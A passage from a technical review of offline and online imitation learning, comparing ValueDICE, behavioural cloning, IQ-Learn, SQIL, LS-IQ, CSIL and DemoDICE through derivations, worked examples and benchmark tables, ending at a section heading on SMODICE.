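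Their example is a cliff that the agent can never climb back up. If T = 100 and the learner steps off with probability 0.1 at the first step only, the average mismatch ε is 0.001 per step, but the expected loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is εT². Methods such as GAIL compare the states the learner reaches, so time spent at the bottom adds to the mismatch they measure, and their loss is at most of the order of εT. Li and colleagues point out that this classification mainly describes learners with unlimited data, while their argument is about a finite set of demonstrations.

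### A better cloning baseline

If the two methods have the same optimum on the demonstrated states, the original offline result needs another explanation. Li and colleagues reproduced it with one complete trajectory and five random seeds. ValueDICE again beat cloning, but the cloned policy did well at first and then got worse as training continued, which suggests overfitting.

They then added weight decay to the cloned policy. Even a small amount brought it level with ValueDICE and close to the expert. Stopping training early might also have worked, but offline training provides no measure of the policy's return to show when to stop.

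ValueDICE also depends on regularisation, and it did poorly without the orthogonal penalty on its policy. Overfitting may also explain the decline that Sun and colleagues saw in ValueDICE during the offline SoftDICE tests.

In another variant, with γ set to zero, ValueDICE ignores all later consequences of an action. It could still outperform the unregularised clone, so its advantage didn't require planning ahead. Li and colleagues also tracked the cloning loss of ValueDICE's policy during training, and from this they conclude that the two methods are closely related in practice as well as in theory.

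It is less clear why the original clone lost, since it had the same orthogonal penalty as ValueDICE. Part of the reason may be that its network learned both an average action and the spread around it from shared hidden layers. Li and colleagues found that learning the spread this way hurt cloning badly. Their own clone outputs a single action and minimises the squared error. They acknowledge that the original design was meant to make the comparison fair, because ValueDICE's policy is also random.

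Their experiments therefore show that well-regularised behavioural cloning can match ValueDICE on these tasks, but not that orthogonal regularisation accounts for all of ValueDICE's lead in the original test.

### Complete and subsampled demonstrations

Li and colleagues next let the learner practise in the environment. With one complete trajectory, ValueDICE again learned faster than DAC. But its online learning curves looked much like its offline ones, so the practice had added little. ValueDICE seems to have needed few environment steps mainly because it could learn the task from the recorded trajectory alone.

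The result reversed when the training data contained only every twentieth step of ten trajectories. ValueDICE failed, while DAC still worked. For 1,000-step trajectories, this leaves about 500 state-action pairs, half as many as in one complete trajectory. DAC's success shows that these were enough to learn from.

Li and colleagues suspect an optimisation problem. DAC uses a target network, a slowly updated copy of the value network, to estimate the value of the next state. ValueDICE has no such copy, so its value estimates depend on other estimates that are also changing, and they can diverge. Li and colleagues argue that ValueDICE avoids this problem when trajectories are complete, because it then behaves like behavioural cloning.

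Their experiments don't isolate this cause, because they didn't add a target network to ValueDICE and the two algorithms differ in many other ways. The theory also fits ValueDICE imperfectly. The classic examples of divergence involve methods that treat the next state's value as fixed when computing a gradient. ValueDICE's pseudocode differentiates through the values of both the current and next states, so for a fixed policy it descends a single objective.

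Camacho, Faust and colleagues (2021) offer a different explanation in *SparseDice*. They say that ValueDICE tends to overfit when the demonstrations have gaps in time, and they add regularisation losses to counter this. Ofir Nachum co-wrote both papers.

The form of the objective suggests how this could happen. In a complete trajectory, most demonstrated states appear twice in the expert term, and the value ν at such a state has a minus sign in the transition into it and a plus sign in the transition out of it. Subsampling usually removes the transition out. Training can then lower the objective by raising ν at the state a retained transition leads to, and no other expert transition opposes the change. With exact calculations and no replay data, the divergence would be infinite for every policy, including the expert's, because an agent can't get from one retained state to the next without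 passing through the 19 discarded ones.

Replay data can fill these gaps, but only after the learner has visited the missing states. DAC needs this less because its discriminator scores each expert pair separately and its critics learn from the learner's own transitions, which are complete.

### Why one trajectory is enough for cloning

Cloning succeeds with a single trajectory despite its reputation for compounding errors. Li and colleagues attribute this to two features of the MuJoCo walking tasks: the transitions are almost deterministic, and the starting states lie in a small range. In a deterministic environment, a clone that starts where the expert did and copies every action retraces the whole demonstration, so errors don't compound. With random transitions, even a perfect copy of the recorded actions can lead to a state outside the recording.

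A clone can't copy continuous actions exactly, so the explanation also requires that small errors have little effect on performance. The experiments suggest that this is true of these tasks, at least with suitable regularisation.

Subsampling removes the advantage because it leaves out most of the states along the expert's path. Ho and Ermon's clones were trained only on subsampled recordings, so their low scores on the walking tasks can't be compared with ValueDICE's results on complete ones. A fair comparison has to train both methods on the same number of trajectories and the same steps from each.

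Li and colleagues conclude that many of these tasks aren't hard when the learner has even one complete demonstration, and they ask for benchmarks with random transitions and more varied starting states. They claim only that ValueDICE and behavioural cloning are closely connected offline, and that training is unstable in some online settings. They don't regard ValueDICE as weaker than cloning, and they think its ideas remain useful for other imitation and offline learning algorithms.

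### Tests on other tasks

The results outside the MuJoCo benchmark are mixed. Jarrett, Bica and van der Schaar (2020), in *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching*, compared ValueDICE and behavioural cloning offline on four control tasks with discrete actions. They trained each method 50 times, using ten sets of demonstrations and five network initialisations for each set. The table gives the average return, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1.

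| Task | Cloning, 1 trajectory | ValueDICE, 1 trajectory | Cloning, 15 trajectories | ValueDICE, 15 trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| CartPole | 0.32 | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| LunarLander | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| BeamRider | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

ValueDICE's clearest win was on CartPole with three trajectories, where it scored 0.74 and cloning scored 0.61. Its lead on BeamRider, an Atari game, was smaller than the margins of error. On LunarLander it stopped improving at about 0.4, no matter how many demonstrations it had. Jarrett and colleagues had adapted the original code to discrete actions and kept its settings for regularisation and learning rates, so poor tuning may have caused that failure.

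They also tested how well both methods predicted doctors' treatment decisions in intensive-care records. ValueDICE predicted 87.5% of decisions about ventilators correctly, and cloning 86.1%. With antibiotics included, the figures were 70.7% and 69.6%. These scores measure agreement with the doctors' actions in recorded situations, so the small differences provide little evidence of how either policy would cope with its own mistakes.

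In the PyBullet simulator, Swamy and colleagues found that behavioural cloning matched the expert's performance given enough data. Their offline method, AdVIL, matched both cloning and ValueDICE on most tasks and needed about a tenth of ValueDICE's computation. On HalfCheetah, an online method they developed learned a strong policy from far fewer demonstrations than cloning needed. Interacting with the environment can therefore help even on a task that cloning can learn with enough data.

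*Planning for Sample Efficient Imitation Learning* (2022) includes a later online comparison on the DeepMind Control Suite, where tasks have harder starting states than the usual benchmarks. Walker, for instance, starts on the ground and has to stand up before it can walk. The demonstrations were 20 complete trajectories for Reacher and Humanoid and five for the other tasks. The table gives averages over three seeds, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

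| Task | Environment steps allowed | Cloning | ValueDICE | DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 10,000 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Ball-in-cup | 10,000 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Reacher | 50,000 | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Finger | 50,000 | 0.76 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| Cheetah | 50,000 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Walker | 50,000 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| Hopper | 50,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Humanoid | 500,000 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

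Cloning did better than ValueDICE on six of the eight tasks, even though it never used the environment. So complete trajectories don't guarantee that ValueDICE will do as well as cloning. However, the small budgets put the online methods at a disadvantage. DAC reached the expert's level on most tasks within 200,000 steps. ValueDICE's original settings also use a very low policy learning rate and only four updates per environment step, so 10,000 steps may be too few to train it.

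The exception is Walker, where ValueDICE scored more than three times as high as cloning. This fits the idea that varied starting states favour online matching, since an agent that has to get up from many different positions should benefit from practice. But Walker is only one task, and ValueDICE's failures on the others show that varied starts alone don't give it an advantage.

### Demonstrations from different experts

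The algorithm that trained the expert also affects ValueDICE's results. *Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)*, a second paper led by Sun (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2021), compared ValueDICE with its own method on HalfCheetah. That method uses a classifier to sort the learner's transitions into expert-like behaviour, which gets a fixed reward of 1, and other behaviour, which gets 0. Each test used 20 trajectories from an expert trained with TRPO, SAC, DDPG or TD3.

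ValueDICE learned efficiently from the TRPO demonstrations, which came from ValueDICE's own public code release, but it did worse with the other three sets of demonstrations. With the DDPG set, it improved for about 50,000 steps and then levelled off below the expert. D2-Imitation was more consistent across the four sets.

Sun and colleagues suggest that matching distributions becomes ill-posed when the expert is deterministic, as DDPG and TD3 policies are. This can't be the whole explanation, because ValueDICE also had trouble with SAC's policies, which are stochastic. The SAC demonstrations may have posed a different problem, since most of their actions were close to the robot's torque limits. Sun and colleagues observe that a policy network whose output only approaches those limits has difficulty reproducing such actions.

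The comparison doesn't include behavioural cloning, so we can't tell whether these demonstrations were harder for all imitation methods or only for ValueDICE. Still, a researcher who tested ValueDICE only on the usual TRPO demonstrations would overestimate how reliably it learns HalfCheetah.

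## Learning a value function with an implicit reward

ValueDICE trains its value function ν and its policy against each other, which may be one reason its results vary so much between tasks. *IQ-Learn* (Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2021) avoids this adversarial training by learning a single Q-function and computing both the reward and the policy from it.

### The inverse Bellman operator

Reinforcement learning normally starts from a reward and uses the Bellman equation to find the Q-function. The equation also works in the other direction:

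r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[V(s′)],

where V(s) is the average value of the policy's actions in s. This is the inverse Bellman operator. In the three-state task with γ = 0.9, the expert's Q-values are 0.9 for going from s1 to s2, 1 for going to the goal and 0.81 for turning back. The operator turns them into 0.9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0, 1 − 0 = 1 and 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0, which is the hidden reward. As with DualDICE's change of variables, the correspondence is one to one for a fixed policy, so a search over Q-functions misses nothing.

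IQ-Learn uses maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which the agent also earns a bonus of −log π(a|s) for each action. The value of a state is then V^π(s) = E_{a∼π}[Q(s, a) − log π(a|s)]. For a given Q, the policy with the highest value in every state is

π_Q(a|s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_{a′} exp Q(s, a′),

and its value is V*(s) = log Σ_{a′} exp Q(s, a′). The Q-function therefore determines the policy as well as the reward. With Q-values of 1 and 0.81 at s2, this policy would go to the goal only 55% of the time, so programs scale the bonus down. With a weight of 0.01, which Garg and colleagues often use, it would almost never turn back.

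### A single function to optimise

Ho and Ermon's problem, written with rewards instead of costs, is

max_r min_π { E_{d^E}[r] − E_{d^π}[r] − H(π) − ψ(r) }.

If r is Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)], the learner's expected reward and entropy bonus add up to (1 − γ)E[V(s_0)], by the same cancellation that gave ValueDICE its starting-state term. The best response to a given Q is π_Q, so the inner minimisation disappears. What remains is

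max_Q { E_{d^E}[φ(Q(s, a) − γE[V*(s′)])] − (1 − γ)E[V*(s_0)] },

where φ(r) is r minus a penalty on r. The first term raises the implied reward of the expert's actions. The second keeps the Q-function from assigning a high value to everything. In a task small enough to store in a table, the objective is concave in Q, so it has no false peaks in which training could get stuck.

The penalty determines the divergence, as in GAIL. Garg and colleagues mostly use φ(r) = r − cr², which corresponds to the χ² divergence

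χ²(d^π, d^E) = Σ (d^π − d^E)² / d^E,

multiplied by 1/(4c). The best reward for a fixed policy is (1 − d^π/d^E)/(2c). It never exceeds 1/(2c), but it has no lower limit, because d^π/d^E is infinite wherever the learner does something the expert never does.

With continuous actions, the sum in V* is intractable, so IQ-Learn trains a separate policy towards π_Q with SAC's usual update. ValueDICE instead updates its policy along the gradient of the shared objective. Garg and colleagues show that this gradient can point away from π_Q when the implied rewards are outside the range where φ increases.

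They also avoid estimating the second term from starting states alone, since this led to overfitting. For the occupancy measure of any policy, the average of V(s) − γV(s′) equals (1 − γ)E[V(s_0)], so the program can use other transitions. Online, half of them come from the replay buffer and half from the expert. Offline, all of them come from the expert, and the objective simplifies to minimising

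−E_{d^E}[Q(s, a) − V*(s)] + c E_{d^E}[(Q(s, a) − γV*(s′))²].

Since Q(s, a) − V*(s) equals log π_Q(a|s), the first term is the ordinary cloning loss. Offline IQ-Learn is therefore behavioural cloning with a penalty on the size of the implied rewards. The penalty links each demonstrated state to the next. In a test on CartPole, removing this link by setting γ to zero made the agent's returns fall during training.

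Even with the link, the learner doesn't learn how to return from unfamiliar states. When Garg and colleagues started Lunar Lander near the top left corner instead of the centre, the offline agent tended to fly off the screen. Given ten demonstrations, an agent that could practise in the environment learned to move back to the centre and land, with an average return of 250.

### IQ-Learn's results

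The main test used one complete demonstration per task, from experts trained with SAC. The table gives average returns.

| Task | GAIL | DAC | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,312 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,080 | 4,081 | 3,836 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 4,108 | 3,843 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,438 | 1,806 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
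| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 645 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

IQ-Learn came close to the expert on every task, with the largest gap on Humanoid, which has the most joints. However, the comparison leaves out cloning. In a second test with ten demonstrations, cloning scored 1,345 on Hopper, far below what Li and colleagues' results with a regularised clone would suggest. ValueDICE had also done poorly on HalfCheetah with SAC's demonstrations in Sun and colleagues' tests. So IQ-Learn clearly handles these data well, but its lead might shrink against better-tuned baselines.

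On Atari games, IQ-Learn learned from screen images and 20 demonstrations. It scored 807 on Space Invaders, where the expert scored 823, and 3,025 on BeamRider, where the expert scored 4,295. GAIL and ValueDICE still performed near random after a million steps. In a reaching task whose target moves every episode, IQ-Learn scored 485 with five demonstrations and 926 with 50, while GAIL scored 440 with 50. The expert averaged about 990.

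The implied rewards also correlated with the true ones across episodes. The correlation was 0.99 on Hopper, compared with 0.90 for GAIL, but only 0.67 on Pong. A high correlation is easy to get on Hopper because its true reward includes a bonus for staying up, and any reward that adds up over long episodes will correlate with that bonus. Garg and colleagues caution that the implied rewards depend on the environment's dynamics and may not transfer if those change.

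### O-NAIL

Arenz and Neumann's O-NAIL has almost the same structure as IQ-Learn's version for continuous actions, but uses the reverse KL divergence instead of χ². Its extra term, log π_old(a|s), turns −ν into a maximum-entropy Q-function, because the expected future values of log π_old and of the entropy bonus cancel. An ordinary SAC step can then update the policy.

In offline tests on four MuJoCo tasks, O-NAIL did better than ValueDICE and behavioural cloning. Arenz and Neumann play down this result because they used no regularisation and started both methods from a cloned policy. From a random policy, O-NAIL failed to learn with the same settings, while ValueDICE did about as well as before. If the learner and expert behave entirely differently, a thousand updates can train the value function to separate them so sharply that it gives the policy no direction in which to improve.

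### Fixed rewards of one and zero

*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) puts the demonstrations into the agent's replay buffer with a reward of 1, gives every transition the agent collects a reward of 0, and runs ordinary off-policy reinforcement learning. Each batch contains equal numbers of demonstrated and collected transitions. The agent learns to return to demonstrated states because the Bellman equation passes their value back to the states that lead to them.

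Averaging makes SQIL's binary reward more informative. A pair that appears in both the expert's data and the agent's sometimes has a reward of 1 and sometimes 0. The squared Bellman error is smallest when the implied reward is the average of the two, d^E/(d^E + d^R), where d^R is the distribution of the agent's own data. This average is the optimal discriminator's output, D, so SQIL in effect uses D as its reward without training a discriminator. Wang's tests had found that D worked about as well as GAIL's reward.

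Reddy and colleagues changed the starting position in two tasks to see whether agents could recover from situations that the demonstrations did not include. Their baseline was GAIL with DAC's treatment of absorbing states.

| Test | Cloning | GAIL | SQIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing, usual start | 698 | −66 | 704 | 704 |
| Car Racing, car turned sideways | −45 | −97 | 375 | 480 |
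| Lunar Lander, usual start | 93% | 93% | 88% | 89% |
| Lunar Lander, new start | 7% | 67% | 89% | 93% |

Behavioral cloning did well enough from the usual starting states, so the benefit of practicing in the environment appears only from the new ones. From those new states, SQIL's success rate on Lunar Lander fell to 12% when it learned from the demonstrations alone and to 47% when a random policy collected the extra data, so the agent evidently needs to learn from its own mistakes.

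SQIL has not been proven to match the expert's occupancies. As the agent improves, more expert-like transitions enter the buffer with a reward of 0, so Reddy and colleagues stop training once the loss levels off. Garg and colleagues argue that the random mix of 1 and 0 rewards can make training unstable when the agent is close to matching the expert.

### Least-squares inverse Q-learning

With the χ² penalty on the expert's data alone, IQ-Learn was unstable in tasks with continuous actions, so its program also penalises the learner's implied rewards. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, worked out what this change does. The penalty becomes

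ψ(r) = αc E_{d^E}[r²] + (1 − α)c E_{d^π}[r²],

where α is usually 0.5. Apart from the entropy bonus, the reward now maximises

E_{d^E}[r − αcr²] − E_{d^π}[r + (1 − α)cr²].

Completing the square in each term shows that this is equivalent to minimising

α E_{d^E}[(r − r_max)²] + (1 − α) E_{d^π}[(r − r_min)²],

with r_max = 1/(2αc) and r_min = −1/(2(1 − α)c). Replacing r with Q(s, a) − γE[V(s′)] turns each square into a squared Bellman error with a fixed reward. For α = 0.5 and c = 1, the reward is 1 on the expert's data and −1 on the learner's. The method is then SQIL with −1 instead of 0, although it started from a distribution-matching problem and SQIL did not.

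At α = 0.5, the best implied reward is

r*(s, a) = (1/c) (d^E − d^π)/(d^E + d^π),

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. In terms of the optimal discriminator, it is (2D − 1)/c. The table compares it with the best reward under IQ-Learn's original penalty, for the expert and the looper with c = 1.

| State and action | Penalty on expert's data only | Penalty on both |
|---|---|---|
| s1, go to s2 | −0.405 | −0.288 |
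| s2, back to s1 | −∞ | −1 |
| s2, go to goal | 0.095 | 0.105 |
| Absorbing state | 0.095 | 0.105 |

The two rewards are similar except where the looper does something the expert never does. There, the second penalty makes the reward finite, much as replay mixing does in ValueDICE. The penalty also bounds the divergence, so the penalised objective can never exceed 1/c. For the looper, it falls from infinity to 0.066.

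The new penalty depends on the learner's distribution, so the policy should maximise r + (1 − α)cr² rather than r alone. IQ-Learn's policy update omits the extra term. Al-Hafez and colleagues learned it with an additional critic but found that this made little difference. For α = 0.5 and c = 1, the corrected reward is 2D² − ½, which ranks state-action pairs in the same order as the uncorrected reward, 2D − 1. This may be why the correction makes so little difference.

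### Reward bias without a discriminator

Methods with implicit rewards still have to deal with how an episode ends. IQ-Learn sets the value of the absorbing state to zero, so with rewards of 1 and −1, termination bias returns. Early in training, the learner does almost nothing the expert does, so its implied reward is close to −1 per step. An agent learning to walk then gets a higher return by falling immediately than by staggering on.

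SQIL makes the same assumption, but its reward is never negative, so its bias is in the opposite direction. Reddy and colleagues point out that DAC's wrapper doesn't apply to SQIL, which learns no reward. They suggest that SQIL isn't sensitive to this choice because it worked both in tasks where the agent should survive and in tasks where it should finish. But in the three-state task with γ = 0.9, a learner that has matched the expert earns ½ per step, for a return of 0.95, while looping forever would earn it 2.63. SQIL's success on Lunar Lander shows that the bias doesn't always keep the agent from finishing a task, but leaves open how often it does.

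Fixed rewards allow a simple correction. Al-Hafez and colleagues set the value of the absorbing state to

V(s_A) = r_A/(1 − γ),

where r_A is r_max if the transition comes from the expert's data and r_min if it comes from the learner's. This is the value of receiving that reward forever. DAC's researchers had found a closed form of this kind unstable, but their reward changed during training, whereas here it is constant.

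With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, a fall that occurs only in the learner's data now has a value of −100, the lowest possible return, so an agent that stays up can't do worse. Any step that resembles the expert's raises its return. The operator also distinguishes between endings, unlike DAC's shared absorbing state. If the expert opens one door and the learner sometimes opens another, the wrong door has a value of −100. Once the learner opens the right door as often as the expert, that door's targets of 100 and −100 average to 0. This should help on the tasks with several endings where DAC struggled, but LS-IQ's experiments include none of them.

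The paper includes a small test designed to isolate the operator's effect. A point mass starts in one of four squares and has to reach an area in the middle. Entering a red area ends the episode, and the expert never does so. The agent solved the task with the corrected operator but didn't reach the middle consistently with IQ-Learn's.

### LS-IQ's experiments

To stabilise training further, LS-IQ clips its value targets to the range from r_min/(1 − γ) to r_max/(1 − γ), and gives every expert pair the fixed target r_max/(1 − γ) instead of estimating the value of the next state. The fixed target helps in walking tasks, where recordings stop at a time limit and nothing else determines the scale of the Q-function.

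The fixed target also changes the problem, as Al-Hafez and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the learner matches the expert on a gait that repeats forever, with c = 1 and γ = 0.99. The exact method would give every step a value of 0. With the fixed target, the values settle at about 98, because the expert's targets stay at 100 and raise the learner's estimates.

Al-Hafez and colleagues compared LS-IQ with GAIL, VAIL (a variant of GAIL), SQIL and IQ-Learn on five MuJoCo tasks, with 1, 5, 10 and 25 demonstrations and five random seeds. LS-IQ did as well as the other methods or better. The team also built a more realistic task, with 100 demonstrations, in which a simulated Atlas humanoid with ten active joints must walk at 1.25 metres per second.

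One version of IQ-Learn did poorly on Atlas, Walker2d and Hopper, where robots often fall, but not on Ant and HalfCheetah, where nearly all episodes reach the time limit. Termination bias would produce this pattern. A second version, which treats every visited state as a starting state, was less affected.

An ablation on Humanoid gives more direct evidence. It used c = 0.5, so the rewards were 2 and −2 and the lowest possible value was −200.

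| Version | Value of transitions that end the episode | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping and corrected absorbing state | about −200 | learned the task |
| Clipping only | −2 to −6 | some seeds failed |
| Neither | Q-values exploded | large differences between seeds |

In at least two of the failed runs, ordinary transitions had average values close to or below those of falling, so the agent gained little by staying up. In further ablations on all five MuJoCo tasks, the fixed expert target improved performance substantially. Al-Hafez and colleagues justify this target only by intuition and plan to study why it matters so much.

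LS-IQ can also learn without the expert's actions. It trains a model on the agent's own data to infer which action led from one state to the next, then applies the model to the expert's recordings. The model can be used for both because the environment responds to the agent and the expert in the same way, even though they may behave differently. LS-IQ performed about as well with the inferred actions as with the recorded ones.

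These tests show that the corrected operator removes the incentive to fall. Because ending an episode early is a failure in all of them, they don't test whether LS-IQ learns to finish a task promptly.

### A reward from a cloned policy

Watson, Huang and Heess (2023), in *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, start from behavioural cloning and ask which reward would make the cloned policy optimal. Their method, CSIL, uses reinforcement learning that penalises departures from a prior policy p, usually one that chooses uniformly among all actions. With a penalty of strength τ, the best policy q is proportional to p(a|s) exp(Q(s, a)/τ). Solving for Q and applying the inverse Bellman operator gives

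r(s, a) = τ log(q(a|s)/p(a|s)) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The last two terms are reward shaping, so removing them leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The cloned policy is therefore optimal for the "coherent" reward

r̃(s, a) = τ(log q(a|s) − log p(a|s)).

Suppose there are four actions, the prior is uniform, τ is 1, and the clone gives the expert's action a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. The reward is log(0.97/0.25) = 1.36 for the expert's action and log(0.01/0.25) = −3.22 for each of the others. In an unfamiliar state, the clone should revert to the prior, which makes every reward zero. The agent can then earn more reward by returning to the demonstrated states and taking the expert's actions. An ordinary neural network can give a high probability to the wrong action in unfamiliar states, so CSIL uses one designed to revert to the prior.

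CSIL keeps the reward fixed after cloning and doesn't need a discriminator. Cloning should also be a better starting point for CSIL than it was for GAIL in Orsini and colleagues' tests. The cloned policy is already optimal for CSIL's initial reward and critic, so the first updates should change it less.

But a positive reward for every expert-like step, 1.36 in the example, again leads to survival bias in tasks that end on success. CSIL therefore subtracts the highest possible reward in such tasks, so that no reward is positive. The expert's action now gets a reward of 0, any action in an unfamiliar state gets −1.36, and a wrong action in a familiar state gets −4.58. This shift requires knowing that episodes end early only on success. In a walking task where falling ends the episode, it would encourage the robot to fall to avoid further negative rewards.

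### Large robot behaviour models

In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) apply CSIL++, an improved version of CSIL, to pi-0.5, a large model that controls robots from camera images and instructions. Training its billions of parameters by reinforcement learning would take too much computation, so they freeze the model after supervised fine-tuning and train a small second policy. The robot executes the average of the two policies' actions. The large model plans ten actions at a time, while the small policy reacts at every step.

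In a more common design, the small policy learns a correction that is added to the large model's action. This design worked less well with CSIL on most tasks. A policy cloned from the corrections models the large model's errors rather than the expert's behaviour, so the reward derived from it separates expert from non-expert actions less clearly.

The experiments used six simulated manipulation tasks, with 200 demonstrations each and half a million environment steps. An episode ended when the environment signalled success. The table gives median success rates. The strongest baseline, ResFit, learns a correction from a success signal. The last column shows results for pi-0.5 with ten times as many demonstrations.

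| Task | pi-0.5 | CSIL++ | ResFit | pi-0.5, 2,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 84% | 96% | 96% | not tested |
| Coffee | 78% | 98% | 100% | 90% |
| Mug Cleanup | 68% | 80% | 94% | 76% |
| Threading | 14% | 92% | 0% | 2% |
| Nut Assembly | 22% | 27% | 0% | 54% |
| Hammer Cleanup | 98% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

CSIL++ was the only method that matched or improved on pi-0.5 in every task, and it avoided the initial performance drop that the other methods showed in at least some tasks. It exceeded 90% on four tasks (five according to the paper's abstract). On Threading, pi-0.5 often failed to line up for the insertion, but the small policy learned the alignment. Nut Assembly, a long task, remained largely unsolved.

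One baseline isolates the value of the learned reward fairly well. It had the same small policy, cloning phase and demonstrations as CSIL++, but learned from a reward of −1 per step until success. It also lacked the penalty for leaving the cloned policy, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the reward from that of the penalty. The baseline reached 82% on Square and no more than 12% on any other task.

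On a physical robot pushing a cube along a track, CSIL++ reached near-perfect performance after 50,000 steps, or about 28 minutes of interaction. Giving pi-0.5 another 50,000 steps of expert demonstrations raised its success rate only to about 50%. Both results come from 25 test episodes on one task. Scherer and colleagues note that CSIL++ needs a reasonably good cloned policy to start from and will reinforce any bad habits in the demonstrations, such as hesitation.

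### Fine-tuning language models

In text generation, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the text with that token added. A language model already produces a score, or logit, for every possible token and converts the scores to probabilities with the same formula as π_Q. Its logits can therefore serve as Q-values without a second network.

The offline IQ-Learn objective then becomes the usual next-token loss plus a penalty on the implied rewards. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024) fine-tune language models on fixed datasets with this kind of objective. They report clear advantages over next-token training alone, especially in keeping the model's outputs diverse while it performs well on the task.

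The end-of-text token ends the episode, so its implied reward again depends on the value assigned to what follows. If that value is zero, the implied reward is the token's logit. Adding a constant k to every logit then leaves the probabilities unchanged, but changes the last token's reward by k and each earlier token's reward by only (1 − γ)k. The choice of that value therefore affects how the penalty divides a text's reward between its ending and the rest.

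With a fixed dataset, this can do only limited damage, because the expert's text determines where each episode ends and the next-token loss trains the end-of-text token directly. The risk is greater when a model learns from answers it generates, because its own output then determines where each answer ends. A positive reward for every token would favour long answers, and a negative reward would favour short ones, as with the walking robots. R-AIRL, the adversarial method of Fanconi and colleagues, faces this risk in principle when it gives each token a log-ratio reward.

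## Adding non-expert data when demonstrations are few

A learner that has only a few demonstrations and can't practise in the environment has no data on how to return to the expert's states after a mistake. One remedy is to give it a second, larger set of recordings, such as failed attempts or random movements. *DemoDICE* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2022) calls these recordings imperfect demonstrations and doesn't assume their quality is known.

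Bad behaviour can still contain useful steps. On the ring task, the demonstrations covered only states 0, 1 and 2. A recording of an agent wandering at random would include steps from 5 to 4, from 4 to 3 and from 3 to 2. The expert took none of these steps, but together they lead back to the states in the demonstrations.

Cloning all the data would copy the wandering too. If a tenth of the data comes from the expert and the rest from a random policy, the clone's expected return is only a tenth of the way from random to expert. So the learner has to weight some recorded steps more than others. *Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) and *Imitation Learning from Imperfection* (Li, Xu and colleagues) take the weights from a discriminator, so state-action pairs that resemble the expert's count most. But on the ring, a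 weight based only on resemblance would be close to zero for the step from 5 to 4. *How to Leverage Diverse Demonstrations in Offline Imitation Learning* (Yue, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead selects steps by the states they lead to, and its method did best on 20 of 21 benchmarks. DemoDICE also accounts for where a step leads, but through the flow condition.

### DemoDICE

Let d^D be the distribution of all the recorded data, the expert's included. DemoDICE looks for the occupancy measure d that minimises

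D_KL(d‖d^E) + α D_KL(d‖d^D),

subject to the flow condition. The first term is ValueDICE's objective. The second, with strength α, keeps the learner close to behaviour for which it has data.

Since log(d/d^E) = log(d/d^D) − log(d^E/d^D), minimising this sum is the same as maximising

E_d[r(s, a)] − (1 + α) D_KL(d‖d^D), with r(s, a) = log(d^E(s, a)/d^D(s, a)).

The reward r is DAC's log-ratio reward with a fixed dataset in place of the replay buffer, and a discriminator can estimate it the same way.

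The flow condition is one equation per state, so it needs one Lagrange multiplier ν(s) per state. Adding the multipliers and collecting the terms that contain d gives

(1 − γ)E[ν(s_0)] + E_d[e(s, a)] − (1 + α) D_KL(d‖d^D),

where e(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[ν(s′)] − ν(s). This has to be maximised over d and minimised over ν. It is concave in d and linear in ν, so the order doesn't matter, and the maximum over d has a closed form:

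d(s, a) = d^D(s, a) w(s, a), with w(s, a) = exp(e(s, a)/(1 + α)) / E_{d^D}[exp(e/(1 + α))].

Substituting it leaves a single convex problem in ν:

min_ν (1 − γ)E[ν(s_0)] + (1 + α) log E_{d^D}[exp(e(s, a)/(1 + α))].

Both averages use only recorded data. According to *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026), the program first trains the discriminator, then ν, and then a policy by weighted behavioural cloning, which maximises E_{d^D}[w(s, a) log π(a|s)].

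The function ν acts as a value function for returning to expert behaviour. Suppose a robot has strayed into a state where the data contain two non-expert actions, equally common and with the same reward r. One leads back to the expert's path, where ν is 3 higher than where the other leads. With γ = 0.9 and a very small α, the action that leads back gets e^2.7, or about 15, times the weight of the other, so the cloned policy chooses it 94% of the time. With α = 1 the policy chooses it 79% of the time, because the penalty keeps the policy closer to the data.

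In ValueDICE, each policy update changes the optimization problem for ν, and training relies on ν's estimates for actions that aren't in the data. In DemoDICE, ν depends only on the state, and its optimization problem doesn't involve the policy. Kim and colleagues report that replacing the max-min problem with a convex one makes training much more stable. Like ValueDICE, DemoDICE is still biased because it uses a single recorded next state for each transition.

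The penalty also changes which behavior is optimal. Suppose an expert passes an obstacle on the left half the time, but 90% of all the recorded passes are on the left. With α = 1, the optimal d is proportional to the square root of d^E × d^D, so the learner goes left 75% of the time, even with unlimited data. ValueDICE's replay mixing doesn't have this effect. *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* (2023) argues that the penalty is too conservative when most of the data are poor. Its method, RelaxDICE, loosens the penalty. Across 22 such settings, it improved on the best earlier offline method by over 30% on average.

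### SMODICE: matching states without expert actions

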